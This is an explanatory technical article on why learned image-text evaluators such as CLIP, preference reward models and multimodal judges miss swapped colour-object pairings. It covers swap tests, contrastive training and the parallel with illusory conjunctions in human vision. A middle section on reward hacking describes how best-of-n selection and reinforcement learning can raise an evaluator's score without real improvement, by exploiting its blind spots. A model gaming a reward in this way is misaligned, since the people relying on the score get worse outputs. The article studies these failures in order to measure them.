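# Attribute binding failures in learned evaluators and how optimizers exploit them

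## Objects, attributes and learned evaluators

Attribute binding is the assignment of each property in a scene to the object that has it. Suppose a user gives an image generator the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" and gets back a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. The picture contains a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue, but each color is on the wrong object. This kind of error is called a misbinding. The term also applies to judgements, so a person or program that looks at this picture and reports a red cube has made a misbinding too.

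Image generators routinely swap colours between objects. *Color Bind* (2025) found that much of the colour error in prompts with several objects comes from generators switching colours between the objects or letting one colour leak into another. In *ColorSwap*, Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024) assembled pairs of captions that differ only in which object gets which colour, with an image for each. They generated eight images per caption with Stable Diffusion, and sometimes none of the eight was right. *TILT* (2026), which presents a method for prompts that combine several concepts, still reports this failure. A request for "a brown banana and a green bear" produced both objects with their colours swapped. Another request, for a bus below a toothbrush, produced the bus but no toothbrush. A simple list of the picture's contents would reveal the missing toothbrush but not the swapped colours.

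That difference matters because people no longer do most of the checking. Developers instead use learned evaluators, which are trained models that score outputs, and then select or train their systems for high scores.

### Same words, different scene

The captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words in a different order. Any score that does not depend on word order must therefore be the same for both captions when they are paired with the same image.

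A bag of features, or a bag of words in the case of text, is a representation that records which features are present but not how they combine. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) applied the term to models that relate images to text in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. They gave each model a photograph with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, like "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". CLIP, OpenAI's widely used image-text matching model, chose the correct caption 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BLIP, another such model, reached 88 per cent, so the label fits some models much better than others.

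Lo (2026) states the tie as a theorem in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. If the text encoder's output depends only on which words occur in the caption, the caption and its swapped version receive the same vector, so their scores are exactly equal. This holds for every image encoder, so improving the image encoder cannot make up for a text encoder that discards which attribute belongs to which object.

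An evaluator that reads captions as a bag of words can choose the wrong picture even if its image encoder is perfect. It may give quite different scores to a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and to one with the colours exchanged. But the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" have the same vector, so the same picture scores higher for both, by the same amount, and is the wrong choice for one of them. A clear gap between the two pictures' scores is therefore no evidence that the evaluator registers which colour belongs to which object.

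### Three kinds of learned evaluator

A similarity scorer takes an image and a text and returns one number. One network turns the image into a vector v, another turns the text into a vector c, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom cancels the effect of their lengths. CLIP compares images and captions this way. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web by contrastive training, which raises the cosine of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) turned the cosine into a metric for captions. The observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the published score rescales them to 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. Image and text are combined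 only when the two vectors are multiplied. The score can therefore reflect which colour is on which shape only if both vectors already contain that information in a form that the multiplication can match up.

A reward model also returns one number for a prompt and an image, but its training data are human choices. Annotators see two images for the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring image x₁ to image x₂ for prompt c depends only on the difference between their rewards:

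P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward higher by 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such data can determine only differences in reward, so a single reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

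Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type on 1.17 million comparisons in *HPSv3*. Their annotators weighed aesthetics, closeness to the prompt and overall coherence together and gave one verdict. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model can predict the choices well from looks alone, because the two images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and correctness all at once. A reward learned this way can fail to reflect whether each attribute is paired with the right object.

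The third type, the judge model, is a general multimodal language model that answers questions in words. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge's task as scoring a written response, given a question and an image. The judge may therefore be evaluating a sentence about a picture, and the misbinding may be in that sentence. Judges can also score pictures. Su and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Is this a good image of:", followed by the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. This gives a continuous score without the extra training on human choices between images that is used to produce a reward model.

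These types differ much more in how they produce a score than in their underlying models. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) survey the evaluators in use in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* and note that several popular reward models are CLIP or BLIP with further training on human preferences. HPSv3 starts from a multimodal language model instead. A reward model may therefore inherit weak binding from its base model, or start with strong binding and lose it in further training.

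### The swap test

The direct way to find out whether an evaluator registers pairing is to exchange two attributes and see what happens to the score. Write S(I, c) for the score of image I with caption c, and c′ for the caption with its colours exchanged. The swap test measures the margin

M = S(I, c) − S(I, c′)

In the running example, I is a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, c is the original prompt and c′ is "a blue cube and a red sphere". A positive margin means the evaluator ranks the correct pairing higher. A margin near zero means it barely distinguishes the two pairings. A negative margin is worse, because the evaluator does distinguish them but ranks the wrong one higher.

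Most published results reduce the margin to an accuracy, the share of items on which M is above zero. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran CLIP on captions of the "red cube and blue sphere" type. Its accuracy was close to chance, at 0.56 on rendered scenes of simple shapes and 0.51 and 0.50 on two sets of rendered animals. An accuracy of one half could come from margins that are all practically zero, or from sizeable margins of which half have the wrong sign, and those are different problems for anyone selecting outputs by score. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) displays a handful of attribute pairs from one of the animal sets, and CLIP's margin is negative on every one. These examples were chosen for a figure, so they establish that CLIP sometimes scores the error higher but are weak evidence of how often.

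Su and colleagues tested all three types of evaluator on the same swapped captions from the SugarCrepe benchmark, where guessing scores 50 per cent. CLIP scored 71.9 per cent, the reward model HPSv3 scored 72.1, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used as a judge, scored 95.7. HPSv3 was itself trained from a Qwen-family model, so they attribute its lower score to its preference training. CLIP did far better here than on the rendered scenes, where it was near chance, so a swap score depends on the test as well as the model.

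The margin above compares two captions for the same picture. Su and colleagues prefer this because two pictures always differ in more than their colours, and a difference in attractiveness could outweigh the colour difference being tested. But a system that picks among images faces the reverse comparison, S(I, c) − S(I′, c), where I′ is the picture with the exchanged colours. *ColorSwap* tests this too. A model passes an item only if it finds the right picture for both captions. Guessing would pass 25 per cent of items, and CLIP passed 14.67 per cent. A score below chance would be expected if one picture of a pair tends to outscore the other regardless of the caption.

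### Policies, optimizers and reward hacking

The policy is the model whose outputs the evaluator scores. Formally, it is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. For the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", an image generator has some probability of producing the correct picture, another of producing the picture with the colors swapped, and so on for every other picture it could produce.

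An optimizer is any procedure that pushes outputs towards higher scores, even if it never finds the best possible output. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, likewise require only that the search tend to move towards higher reward. Best-of-n selection is the simplest case: it draws n candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With this penalty, it maximizes the expected value of r(x, c) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model. Gradient ascent can be used when the evaluator is differentiable. It repeatedly uses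 the slope of the score to find which small change to the generator's weights, or to the random noise from which it starts, would raise the score fastest, and then makes that change.

Reward hacking is a rise in the evaluator's score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Definitions vary in strictness. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) requires only that performance not genuinely improve, while Skalse and colleagues require the evaluator and the true objective to rank two policies in opposite orders. Much reward hacking does not involve binding. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on a human-preference reward, its pictures drifted towards unrealistic, over-saturated colour. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025)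 selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised them, and the selected images became less varied.

How much harm a blind spot does depends on how people use the score. Suppose a team uses a similarity scorer only to report a generator's average quality. If one picture in twenty has its colours swapped and the scorer misses every swap, the reported average will be slightly too high, but the pictures will be unaffected. The scorer may even look excellent by the usual standard for such metrics. In tests by Hessel and colleagues, CLIPScore agreed with human ratings of captions better than earlier metrics that relied on human-written reference captions, and it picked the true caption over one with a wrong noun (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle") 87 per cent of the time. A scorer could achieve both results while performing near chance on swaps, provided that few captions in the tests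 differ only in which attribute goes with which object.

Suppose the team generates ten pictures for the running prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is useful at first, because the picture with no sphere and the one with two cubes score low and are dropped. The remaining pictures all contain red, blue, a cube and a sphere, so their ranking depends on whatever else affects the score, such as sharpness or lighting. If the sharpest one has a blue cube, that is the picture the user gets. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by this kind of change. A reward can track the true goal well across the outputs of an ordinary policy, then stop tracking it once an optimizer has changed which outputs are produced. They found the pattern in four realistic settings, including language models trained on human feedback. Wang, Tian and colleagues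 (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the weakness to compression, because an evaluator that reduces many qualities to one number will give the same number to outputs of different worth.

Some omissions from a reward are safe even under optimization, as an example from Skalse and colleagues shows. A robot cleans rooms whose true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while its reward counts every room as 1. This reward never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order. If the kitchen's true value were 3, it would, because cleaning the attic and bedroom would earn 2 and cleaning the kitchen alone would earn 1, even though the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). Roughly, a reward can safely leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any detail it keeps. The pairing of attributes with objects easily fails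 that condition, since someone who asked for a red cube would accept a slightly softer picture to get one.

However, an evaluator's blindness to misbindings does not by itself push an optimizer to produce more of them. When the margin is exactly zero, the rate of swapped colours depends on the policy's existing tendencies and on any other traits that accompany the swap. If the margin is negative, the misbound blue cube scores higher than the correct version.

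## Illusory conjunctions in human vision

Like learned evaluators, people sometimes combine features that belong to different objects, a perceptual error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. For example, someone who glimpses a red cube beside a blue sphere will occasionally report a blue cube. To study these errors, psychologists had to distinguish a wrong pairing from a failure to see the colour. Anyone who tests a learned evaluator faces the same problem.

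Much of this work began as a test of feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade (1980) set out in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. On this theory, the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Attention then moves to one location at a time and joins the features there into an object. In *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects*, Treisman (1982) suggests that joining needs attention because the visual system may keep a separate map for each kind of feature, and each map may record only relations such as "left of", without sharing coordinates with the other maps. The colour map can then register that something is red without recording which shape is red. The visual system still joins unattended features before a person becomes aware of them,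 but it can pair them at random unless expectation constrains the pairing, as it probably would for a yellow sun in a blue sky.

### Searching for one feature or for two

If the theory is right, the number of items on display should hardly affect how long people take to find a single feature, but finding a combination of features should take longer with every added item. Treisman and Gelade showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, mostly green Xs and brown Ts. In one condition the target was a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the Ts. In the other it was any blue letter or any S. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for the green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds to the search for a blue letter or an S. On cards without a target, each extra letter added 67.1 and 25.1 milliseconds, respectively. According to the fitted lines, people needed about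 1.26 seconds to find the green T on a card of 30 letters and 0.54 seconds to find the single feature. With one letter on the card, the two tasks took about equally long.

The slope for finding the green T was a little under half the slope for deciding that it was absent. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, on average about halfway through. Practice did not change the pattern, even for two volunteers who did 1,664 trials each. Difficulty alone did not explain it either. Searching for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones was slower on average than searching for the green T, yet the times did not rise in a straight line as items were added.

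However, Treisman acknowledges that some models that process all items at once also predict straight lines, so the lines do not prove item-by-item checking. She therefore also relied on other evidence, including the more striking prediction that people who cannot focus their attention should sometimes join features wrongly.

### The 1982 experiments

Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested that prediction in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. Prinzmetal (1981) describes one of their experiments in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*. People briefly saw a row of three coloured letters with black digits at the sides. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on any one letter, and then say whether a particular target, such as a red N, had appeared.

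When a red N was present, people reported it 68 per cent of the time. The informative trials were those without one. Some of these displays contained red and an N separately, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others contained no red, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S. People wrongly reported a red N on 35 per cent of trials of the first kind and 22 per cent of the second.

The 22 per cent is a baseline for misreading colours and guessing. A person who reports a red N when the card had no red on it must have made one of these errors, because there was no red to pair wrongly with the N. People presumably make them about as often when the card does contain a red X, so only the excess, here 13 percentage points, is evidence of wrong pairing.

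*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) recounts another of the experiments, in which people described a shape instead of answering yes or no. The display held four shapes in two rows, with a black digit on each side. The shapes were circles or triangles, large or small, filled or hollow, and each had its own colour. After the display had gone, a cue marked where one shape had been, and people reported the digits and then that shape's features. They named features of the other three shapes more often than features that had not appeared. This difference disappeared in a further experiment without the digits. The exposures in such work are very short. In Henderson and McClelland's own first experiment, modelled on a later version of the task, the letters stayed up for 129 milliseconds on average.

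People could have answered yes in the search task without seeing a red N, if they remembered "something red, and an N" but not which features belonged together. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this possibility with a matching task, in which people saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two agreed in both colour and shape. The number of feature exchanges between letters that could have produced a false match predicted the errors, independently of how many features matched in total.

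Prinzmetal found further evidence with plus signs. He flashed rows of circles, some with a line inside, and asked whether there had been a plus. People reported a plus that was not there on 18.5 per cent of trials when the display held one vertical and one horizontal line, and on 6 per cent when the two lines were parallel. The errors were more common when the vertical and horizontal lines were in the same row of circles (22 per cent) than in different rows (15 per cent), although the distance between them was the same. Counting features cannot explain that difference. Five of his twelve participants also said, unprompted, that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines.

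### Correcting for guesses

The size of the baseline depends on how many colours a person can choose from. Suppose a display has m objects, all of different colours, and the person picks from k colours. A wrong guess about one object can land on the colour of another object in m − 1 ways and on an absent colour in k − m ways. If people guess evenly, then

conjunction errors expected from guessing = feature errors × (m − 1) / (k − m)

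With three letters and five colours, as in the 1982 search task, the factor is 1, so the two error rates can be compared directly. Henderson and McClelland used two letters and four colours, so the factor is one half. In their first experiment, people gave the target letter the other letter's colour on 7.9 per cent of trials and an absent colour on 5.9 per cent. Subtracting half the second rate from the first leaves about 5 per cent as illusory conjunctions. In the 1989 experiment by Cohen and Ivry that they set out to replicate, the rates were 11.6 and 16.3 per cent. Conjunction errors were less common than absent-colour errors in that experiment, but still about 3.5 points above what guessing would produce.

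People do not always guess evenly, though. In Henderson and McClelland's experiments, colours never repeated within a display, so a person who had noticed the other letter's colour could rule it out. Henderson and McClelland suggest this is why the estimate came out slightly below zero in one condition. Similar colours can make the estimate too high. If a green X appears next to a blue O and someone reports a blue X, the blue may have come from the O, or the person may have mistaken green for blue.

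*Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions* (Ivry and Prinzmetal, 1991) used red, orange, green and blue letters, with red and orange as one similar pair and green and blue as the other. People exchanged colours more often between letters of similar colour. But they also named absent colours more often when those resembled the true one, so part of the first effect must be ordinary misreading. In further experiments, people identified the features almost perfectly, and the similarity effect remained. It also held for letter shapes. Treisman and Schmidt had found no effect of similarity, but they had tested whether two items of the same shape, size and solidity exchange colours more readily. Similarity seems to matter within the dimension that gets exchanged.

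In *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, Ashby and colleagues (1996) called the traditional method of detecting illusory conjunctions fundamentally flawed. In their model, people identify the features correctly but are unsure where each one was, so a colour can end up on a neighbouring shape. This model fitted the data from two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory. Henderson and McClelland accept that there are better methods than subtracting a baseline, but they kept the subtraction because the alternative requires estimates of rarer errors, which they could not make reliably from their data.

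### Does inattention cause the errors?

The claim that attention joins features rested heavily on comparing trials with and without the digit task. But without the digits, people also knew beforehand where the target would appear, had less to remember and could answer immediately. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, set out to remove these differences, along with a difference in exposure time. Their participants looked for a given item among three, with or without two digits to match. Conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors to the same degree in both conditions. Navon and Ehrlich concluded that the excess follows from the nature of the two kinds of error and has no bearing on how features are joined.

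Donk (1999) proposed a different explanation in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*. If a display contains a red T and a green O and a person reports a green T, they may have mistaken the O for the T and reported the O's colour correctly. Donk designed experiments to separate this confusion from faulty joining, and found no sign of faulty joining. In *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001) granted that such confusions can occur but replied that they leave many published findings unexplained. The grouping effect with plus signs looks like one of these findings, since there was no second letter to confuse with the target.

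Henderson and McClelland divide the evidence by the distance between items. Most published cases involve items close together, and they attribute these largely or entirely to crowding, in which neighbouring items in peripheral vision interfere with each other. These errors do not require inattention, since a 1995 experiment found them even when the letters stayed on the screen for 15 seconds. Errors between distant items are rarer and harder to produce, and they seem to depend on a competing task, such as reporting digits. When Henderson and McClelland left the digits on the screen but told people to ignore them, the effect vanished, though they had also made the display fainter and briefer to keep the task equally hard. To test the role of memory, they waited until after the display to tell people whether to report the digits or the letter first. The estimated rate of these errors was 8.6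 per cent with the digits first and 5.4 per cent with the letter first, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

One of their results fits feature integration theory badly. On a common reading of the theory, two letters' features can mix only if both letters lie within the attended region. In these experiments, the errors depended on the target letter's position relative to the nearest digit, and the other letter's position made little difference. More generally, it is hard to get evidence against the theory with this method. The Psychonomic Society, in a piece for its *AP&P Digital Event*, notes that misbindings count in the theory's favour, while their absence can always be blamed on a task that didn't fully occupy attention.

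Evidence from patients with brain damage does not depend on a distracting task. *A world unglued*, a paper on simultanagnosia (difficulty in seeing more than one object at a time), describes R.M., a patient with parietal damage who made frequent illusory conjunctions when he had to read a coloured word and ignore a white one. He was also greatly impaired at saying where items were on a screen. These results fit feature integration theory, in which attention joins features by location, and Ashby's model of uncertain locations equally well.

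### Interference between shared codes

Frankland, Webb and Cohen explain the errors by the way a system represents features. If it uses the same code for red whatever the object, the codes of several objects will interfere when it processes them at once. A simple version shows the problem. Let r, b, k and s be the patterns of activity for red, blue, cube and sphere, and suppose that the patterns just add up. A red cube and a blue sphere then give

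(r + k) + (b + s) = (b + k) + (r + s)

and the right-hand side is a blue cube and a red sphere. The total is the same, so nothing that reads only the total can recover the pairing. Processing one object at a time removes the ambiguity, because r and k are then active without b and s.

A system could avoid misbinding by giving every combination of features its own code, but the number of codes would grow quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 codes if each combination has its own, but only 20 if combinations share a code for each feature. Adding ten sizes raises those numbers to 1,000 and 30. Shared codes also let the system represent a purple cube the first time it encounters one. On this view, misbinding is a side effect of that flexibility, and attending to one object at a time is a way to avoid it.

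On this account, wrong conjunctions should become more common as the number of objects increases. If two objects differ in colour and shape, there is one wrong way to pair all the colours with the shapes. There are 5 wrong ways for three objects and 23 for four. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, a review of perceptual binding, cites neurophysiological work in which wrong conjunctions increase exponentially with the number of objects in a neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds. Similar features should also cause more interference if their codes overlap.

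### The same bookkeeping for machines

The guessing baseline also applies to a judge model that answers in words. Suppose the judge names the cube's colour in 100 pictures of a red cube and a blue sphere, choosing from eight colours, and gets 12 wrong: 6 times it answers "blue" and 6 times it names one of the six absent colours. Guessing evenly among the seven wrong colours would produce only one "blue" for every six answers naming an absent colour. Five of the six "blue" answers are therefore in excess of the baseline, even though the two kinds of error are equally common.

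With a similarity scorer, the comparison has to use captions. In addition to swapping the colours, one can replace one of them with a colour absent from the image, as in "a green cube and a blue sphere". An evaluator that misses both changes may just be poor at recognising colours. If it detects the green cube but misses the swap, it is failing to pair colours with objects. The human work also suggests varying the number of objects and the similarity of the swapped colours, with a matching correction for colours that the evaluator confuses anyway. Researchers have since measured this kind of interference inside multimodal models.

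Even a close match in error patterns would not establish a common mechanism. The errors in people could come from misdirected attention, uncertain locations, crowding, confusion of one item with another or interference between codes, and several of these explanations predict the same excess of errors. People exchange features between distant items only when the display is brief and they have a competing task, whereas CLIP can fail the swap test without a second task. These experiments also have no counterpart to a tie that arises in the text encoder alone.

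## How image-text similarity scores lose the pairing

A similarity scorer can fail the swap test because its image or text vector doesn't encode which attribute belongs to which object, or because both vectors encode this in forms that cosine similarity can't match. In CLIP, the mismatch seems to be the main problem, and it probably comes from the loss OpenAI trained it with.

### The contrastive loss and its shortcut

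Contrastive training works on batches. Take B images with their captions, and write vᵢ for the vector of image i and cⱼ for the vector of caption j. Each image gets a score with each caption:

sᵢⱼ = cos(cⱼ, vᵢ) / τ

Here τ, the temperature, is a small number that stretches the differences between cosines. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the image's own caption from the B captions, if each caption's probability grows exponentially with its score. A second loss does the same for each caption over the B images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the sum of the two losses.

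CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Suppose one batch contains a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the temperature τ is 0.01, and the picture's cosine similarity with its own caption is 0.15 higher than with every other caption. The loss for this picture is then about 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing more to training. An encoder can reach that gap by detecting only red, blue, a cube and a sphere, because the other captions describe unrelated scenes, such as dogs on beaches or wedding cakes.

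The exception is a batch that also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere". If both captions get the same score, the probability of the right one cannot exceed one half, and the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. But a caption and its swapped twin rarely appear in the same batch of web data. If they did in one batch out of a thousand, learning the pairing would lower the average loss on this picture by about 0.0007. Detecting features alone is therefore a shortcut that achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this explanation when they described CLIP as a bag of words.

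### What the training captions leave out

If the explanation is right, a model should learn pairing once features alone are not enough to match the images and captions in its training data. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested this by training small CLIP models from scratch on pictures they fully controlled. Each picture showed one or two handwritten digits on a black grid. The digits varied in colour, size, thickness and rotation, and some had swellings or fractures. A template produced the captions.

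To find realistic settings, they labelled 100 web images by hand, recording how often a picture contains several objects, how often the caption mentions more than one, how many attributes the caption gives each object, and whether one object stands out. They then ran a swap test on each trained model. To avoid mistaking poor colour recognition for misbinding, they counted only pictures in which the model recognised the attribute on both digits.

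With realistic data, the small models chose the correct caption 50 to 55 per cent of the time for each of the six attributes, where guessing would give 50. With the best data settings, these models reached 95 per cent for colour and at least 90 for size, rotation and thickness, but only 62 for fractures and 66 for swellings. Larger models with larger batches reached at least 98 per cent on all six attributes.

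Gurung and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 256 on the realistic data and found almost no change, even though a larger batch is more likely to contain a swapped caption. They conclude that neither batch size nor model size is the obstacle. That is a little too strong, since raising both together brought rotation to 74 per cent and size to 65, although colour stayed at 55.

The best evidence for the shortcut is the effect of caption detail. Binding improved as captions gave more attributes per digit, up to an average of about 3.5, and then got worse. Captions with very few attributes seldom contain anything to swap, while those with very many list features so specific that they identify the picture without any pairing. If models simply had trouble with long captions, that could explain the decline but not the earlier rise.

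Prominent objects also weaken binding. In these experiments, the prominent digit was the one in the centre, and the caption always named it first. A model can then pick the right caption from that digit's features alone. Binding became very poor once more than three quarters of the pictures had a prominent digit. Over 90 per cent of the 100 web images had a prominent object. Adding swapped captions to the realistic data, as in NegCLIP training, raised colour binding to 77 per cent, still well below the 95 per cent reached with better data and no swapped captions.

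The experiments show that the contrastive loss and CLIP's two-encoder design can produce good binding. They also suggest an easy change to real training data, which is to leave the most prominent object out of some captions. However, digits on a grid are very different from photographs, and 100 images are a small sample of the web.

### Sums of features and a component for the pair

A separate question is whether one vector per picture has room for the pairing at all. It does not if a scene's vector is just the sum of its colour and shape vectors, since the two arrangements then tie, like the summed codes in Frankland, Webb and Cohen's account of illusory conjunctions. The repair is to give each object a further component that depends on the pair:

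red cube → u(red) + u(cube) + k · u(red cube)

The vector u(red cube) points in a direction of its own and appears only when a single object is both red and a cube. The number k sets its weight. Suppose all the u vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, so the product of any two different ones is zero. Write F for the sum u(red) + u(blue) + u(cube) + u(sphere). The two scenes are then

correct: F + k · [u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)]

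swapped: F + k · [u(blue cube) + u(red sphere)]

They share F and nothing else, so their product is 4. Each has a squared length of 4 + 2k². The cosine between them is therefore

4 / (4 + 2k²)

The cosine between the two scenes is 1 at k = 0, so they are indistinguishable. It falls to 0.89 at k = 0.5, 0.67 at k = 1 and 0.33 at k = 2. If the text encoder uses the same vectors as the image encoder, the correct caption has a cosine of 1 with the picture, and the margin in the swap test is k² / (2 + k²), or one third at k = 1.

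That last step assumes a lot. Suppose the two encoders agree on the feature vectors but use different directions for the pairs, and let ρ be the cosine between their two vectors for the same pair, with all other pairs still orthogonal. The correct caption now scores (4 + 2ρk²) / (4 + 2k²), and the swapped one still scores 4 / (4 + 2k²). The margin shrinks to

M = ρk² / (2 + k²)

With ρ = 0 and k = 1, both captions score 0.67. Someone could work out the pairing from either the image vector or the caption vector alone, but not from the similarity score.

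### Does the geometry rule out binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no space of this kind can represent both what a picture contains and which attribute belongs to which object. They make the same claim for spatial relations and negation. In the argument about binding below, i(x) is the vector of a picture of object x, t(x) is the vector of its name, and xₐ is object x with attribute a. All vectors have length 1.

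1. The space must sort pictures by content. A picture must be closer to the names of the objects it shows than to other names. Two pictures of the same object with different attributes must be closer to each other than to a picture of another object.
2. The space must also respect attributes. A picture of a red car must be closer to the word "red" than a picture of a black car is, and exchanging two attributes must change the vector: i(xₐ, y_b) · i(x_b, yₐ) < 1.
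3. The best place for a picture of two objects is where its similarity to the two single-object pictures is as high as possible and its similarity to all other objects as low as possible. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, that place is i(x) + i(y), scaled to length 1.
4. An attribute changes an object's vector only slightly, and the change must point towards the attribute's name. So i(xₐ) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a), where δ is small and p is the same for any two objects that are equally related to the attribute.
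5. Putting steps 3 and 4 together, i(xₐ, y_b) and i(x_b, yₐ) are both proportional to (1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b), where q is the corresponding number for attribute b. They are the same vector, which contradicts step 2.

Steps 1 and 2 list requirements for the space. Steps 3 and 4 add assumptions about how the space meets them, and the pair component shows that it can meet them without those assumptions. In one such space, the names have the plain vectors u(cube), u(red) and so on, and a picture of a cube with no particular colour has the vector u(cube). Coloured objects have the pair component with k = 1, a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, and every vector is scaled to length 1.

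The picture of a cube then has a similarity of 1 with the word "cube" and 0 with "sphere". A picture of a cube and a sphere has a similarity of 0.71 with each of their names and 0 with any other object's name. A picture of a red cube has a similarity of 0.33 with a picture of a blue cube and 0 with a picture of a plain sphere. The word "red" has a similarity of 0.58 with the red cube and 0 with the blue one. The two swapped scenes have a similarity of 0.67 with each other, which is less than 1. These values satisfy all the inequalities about objects and attributes at once. The first requirement also includes an inequality about an object's location, which a small location vector would satisfy. If plain pictures also carry a typical colour, the inequalities still hold when the object vectors have slightly more weight than the colour vectors.

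So the contradiction does not follow from the stated inequalities. Step 3 is one gap, because the inequalities require only that some similarities exceed others, not that any be as high as possible. But the counterexample also adds up whole objects, as step 3 does, and it keeps the pairing because each object's vector already contains it. The tie comes from step 4, which assumes that red changes every object by the same vector. Kang and colleagues themselves call this a "strong assumption".

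The paper's supplement tries to relax this assumption by adding random noise to the attribute's contribution, and reports that the similarity of the swapped scenes stays at approximately 1. But the similarity only has to be less than 1. Noise that differs from one pair to the next is a pair component with a small weight k, and at k = 0.1 the similarity is 0.995. Exact orthogonality needs a dimension for every object, attribute and pair, but the inequalities can still hold when the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more nearly orthogonal vectors than exactly orthogonal ones.

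Kang and colleagues infer that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot supply the missing properties. For binding, that would be true if CLIP added attributes as step 4 describes, but whether it does has to be measured.

### The pairing inside each encoder

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP was close to chance on their swap tests, but these tests show only that its two encoders fail in combination. To examine each encoder separately, they froze it and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Each probe learned to name the colour of one shape, such as the cube or the sphere, from the vector of a whole two-object scene. They trained separate probes on image vectors and caption vectors, and tested them on combinations of two coloured objects that had not appeared in training.

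The table gives results on held-out test scenes from their three synthetic sets. CLIP alone was slightly better at choosing between captions on these scenes than on the full sets. The last column gives results for a linear map they trained afterwards.

| Test set | CLIP, correct or swapped caption | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Correct or swapped caption, with linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
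| Coloured shapes | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Animals, attribute tied to left or right | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Animals, colour independent of position | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the second set, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe can succeed just by locating the animal. Koishigarina and colleagues built the third set to remove this clue, and the probes did nearly as well on it.

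The reported baseline for the probes is random guessing, which gives 0.12 with eight colours. This is too lenient for binding, because a probe that knows which two colours are present but not which object has which would score about 0.56 on the coloured shapes. That is slightly more than half because the two objects sometimes share a colour. CLIP's 0.96 is far above both baselines.

The same probes reached an accuracy of 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions on control encoders trained from scratch only to report which colours a scene contains. Both figures are below CLIP's but above 0.56, so these encoders kept some pairing information even though their training did not reward keeping it. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but not that contrastive training put it there.

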